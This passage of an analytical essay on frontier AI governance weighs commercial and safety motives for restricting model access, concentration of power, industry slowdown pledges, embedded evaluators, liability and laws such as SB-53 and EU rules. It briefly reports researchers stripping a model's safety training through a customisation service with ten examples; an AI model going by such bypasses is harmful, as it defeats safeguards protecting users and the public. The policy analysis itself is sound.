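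The framework did affect what OpenAI did, though a strict reader might have expected everything to stop until the new standard was finished. OpenAI could answer that it confirmed the rating only in September, and that the work it allowed already met the new requirements. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the framework provided, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported its plan to change the rules.

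### Does the motive matter if the limit works?

Defenders of closed weights can also argue that a developer's motive for restricting its model is a distraction, because a hospital spared a cyberattack benefits equally whether the developer acted to prevent harm or to save computing power.

Restrictions that serve a commercial purpose may last longer than those that rest on good intentions. OpenAI has normally kept the weights of its strongest models closed since GPT-3 in 2020. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which had no commercial reason behind it, lasted 29 months, and the company never carried it out.

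The opposite view is that developers will lift a restriction adopted for profit once lifting it becomes more profitable, and that this is likely to happen when the model is more dangerous. A more capable model can do more damage but is also worth more to customers, so the revenue lost by restricting it rises with the danger. Nothing ensures that a developer's concern about harm will rise as fast.

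Both sides can be right, because they are concerned with different periods. Software companies that needed a few weeks to repair their code before attackers had Mythos-level tools could benefit from the restriction without knowing why Anthropic had imposed it. A government that plans to rely on developers' restraint for the next ten years needs to know the reason, because chips will become more plentiful, secrets will leak and rivals will catch up, and danger might then be the only reason left to restrict access.

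### Who gets access

Some critics oppose restrictions even when they work as intended, because they let a few companies control who can use and study a powerful technology. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open-weight models can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model through a supervised channel may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unmonitored copies on their own computers.

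Most countries also can't build an alternative. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the GPUs that AI requires. China and the United States together had almost as many GPU-equipped cloud regions as the rest of the world. For a country without such hardware, an open model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only one it controls.

Gomes adds that hosting a model doesn't solve the security problem. Researchers broke the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Toh and Jain reply that a host can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

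Some of the evidence that restrictions displace risk is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around rules, but not that anyone refused access to Mythos Preview found something as dangerous elsewhere. For a while, nothing comparable may have existed. The argument becomes much stronger once a rival publishes a similar model.

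The objection about power is harder to answer. In April 2026 one company chose the roughly 50 organisations that could use the best available tool for finding software flaws, and by June officials in Washington were influencing such choices. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that an authoritarian government could use a pause in releases to shape what models tell people about politics. No public evidence showed that officials had tried this with the models they delayed, but outsiders would find it hard to detect, and restrictions also limit the independent research that might reveal it.

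Toh and Jain accept that open weights allow independent auditing and reduce dependence on a few providers. They would keep weaker models open and restrict only the most capable ones. Independent evaluators would set the levels of access instead of developers. Companies that profit from a restriction would then no longer decide who is exempt from it, though power would still be concentrated.

### The calls to slow down

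In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with the warning but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would benefit the company in the lead, even if its chief executive was sincere.

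Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. Amodei announced in a second essay in November that the company had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also said it had moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and safety.

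This is better evidence of a safety motive than OpenAI's training pauses, which followed incidents that the company had to deal with anyway. But Anthropic could also delay more easily because its Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of competitors' models that month. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It would therefore probably show less restraint if it lost that lead.

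Amodei argues that good practices spread through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the method but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He also thinks the standard at the "top" is still far too low.

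As an experiment, Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research into the capabilities of the next one. It wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can develop its own successor without human involvement. The two rules aren't identical, but a company can accept a much longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

In the earlier example, after the new chips arrived, the developer's reasons for the limit added up to 70 and the revenue forgone was 100. Suppose rivals would take 50 of that 100 while the developer waited. If the law restricts the rivals as well, the developer gives up only the other 50, so it has reason to keep the limit even though neither its values nor the danger has changed.

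### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Outsiders can check the danger and the safeguards | Whether to release the model anyway |
| Published criteria for lifting a limit | Lifting it for another reason becomes a visible breach | Whether to rewrite the criteria |
| Liability | Harm to others costs the developer money | Risks too large or diffuse for a court |
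| Law | Competitors face the same limit | How much to do beyond the legal minimum |

OpenAI began a trial of embedded evaluators in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine the company's models for alignment, along with their safeguards and monitoring. The trial's rules cover talks with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, OpenAI will find it harder to overstate its safeguards or understate a danger. But the arrangement is voluntary, and an evaluator who finds a serious problem can't stop a release. Amodei's proposed law would let government agencies or authorised auditors do so.

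Published criteria would have helped with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic promised to release more widely once its safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic could have made a better promise, for example to keep the limit until an outside team had spent 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without getting a working exploit. New chips wouldn't satisfy that condition, and everyone could see whether the company had met it. OpenAI has moved partly toward such criteria by introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company expects them to slow its releases. They would work as criteria if OpenAI said in advance what evidence it would accept.

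Liability raises the price of causing harm, though it works poorly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer.

Several governments have started to make companies' safety frameworks legally binding. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate in May, Anthropic earned that much in less than 20 minutes, so the fine alone would seldom outweigh the profit from a release. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

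Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be $900 million for a company earning $30 billion a year. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer for refusing. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Gomes objects that stripping the safeguards from an existing model takes almost no computing and so falls far below any such threshold.

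Companies have written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Keeping the documents separate is sensible, but it allows a company to drop a voluntary promise without changing the commitments that a regulator can enforce.

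The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord. It may make a breach more embarrassing, but it does not assure a company that its competitors will comply.

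A binding law would provide that assurance, but it could also give officials more of the discretion they used in June, when OpenAI's executives couldn't explain how the White House had judged their list of customers. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that exceed certain capability thresholds and lack adequate safeguards. Under such a law, a developer would need to know which threshold its model had crossed and what to fix. The public would need the same information to tell a safety decision from a political one.
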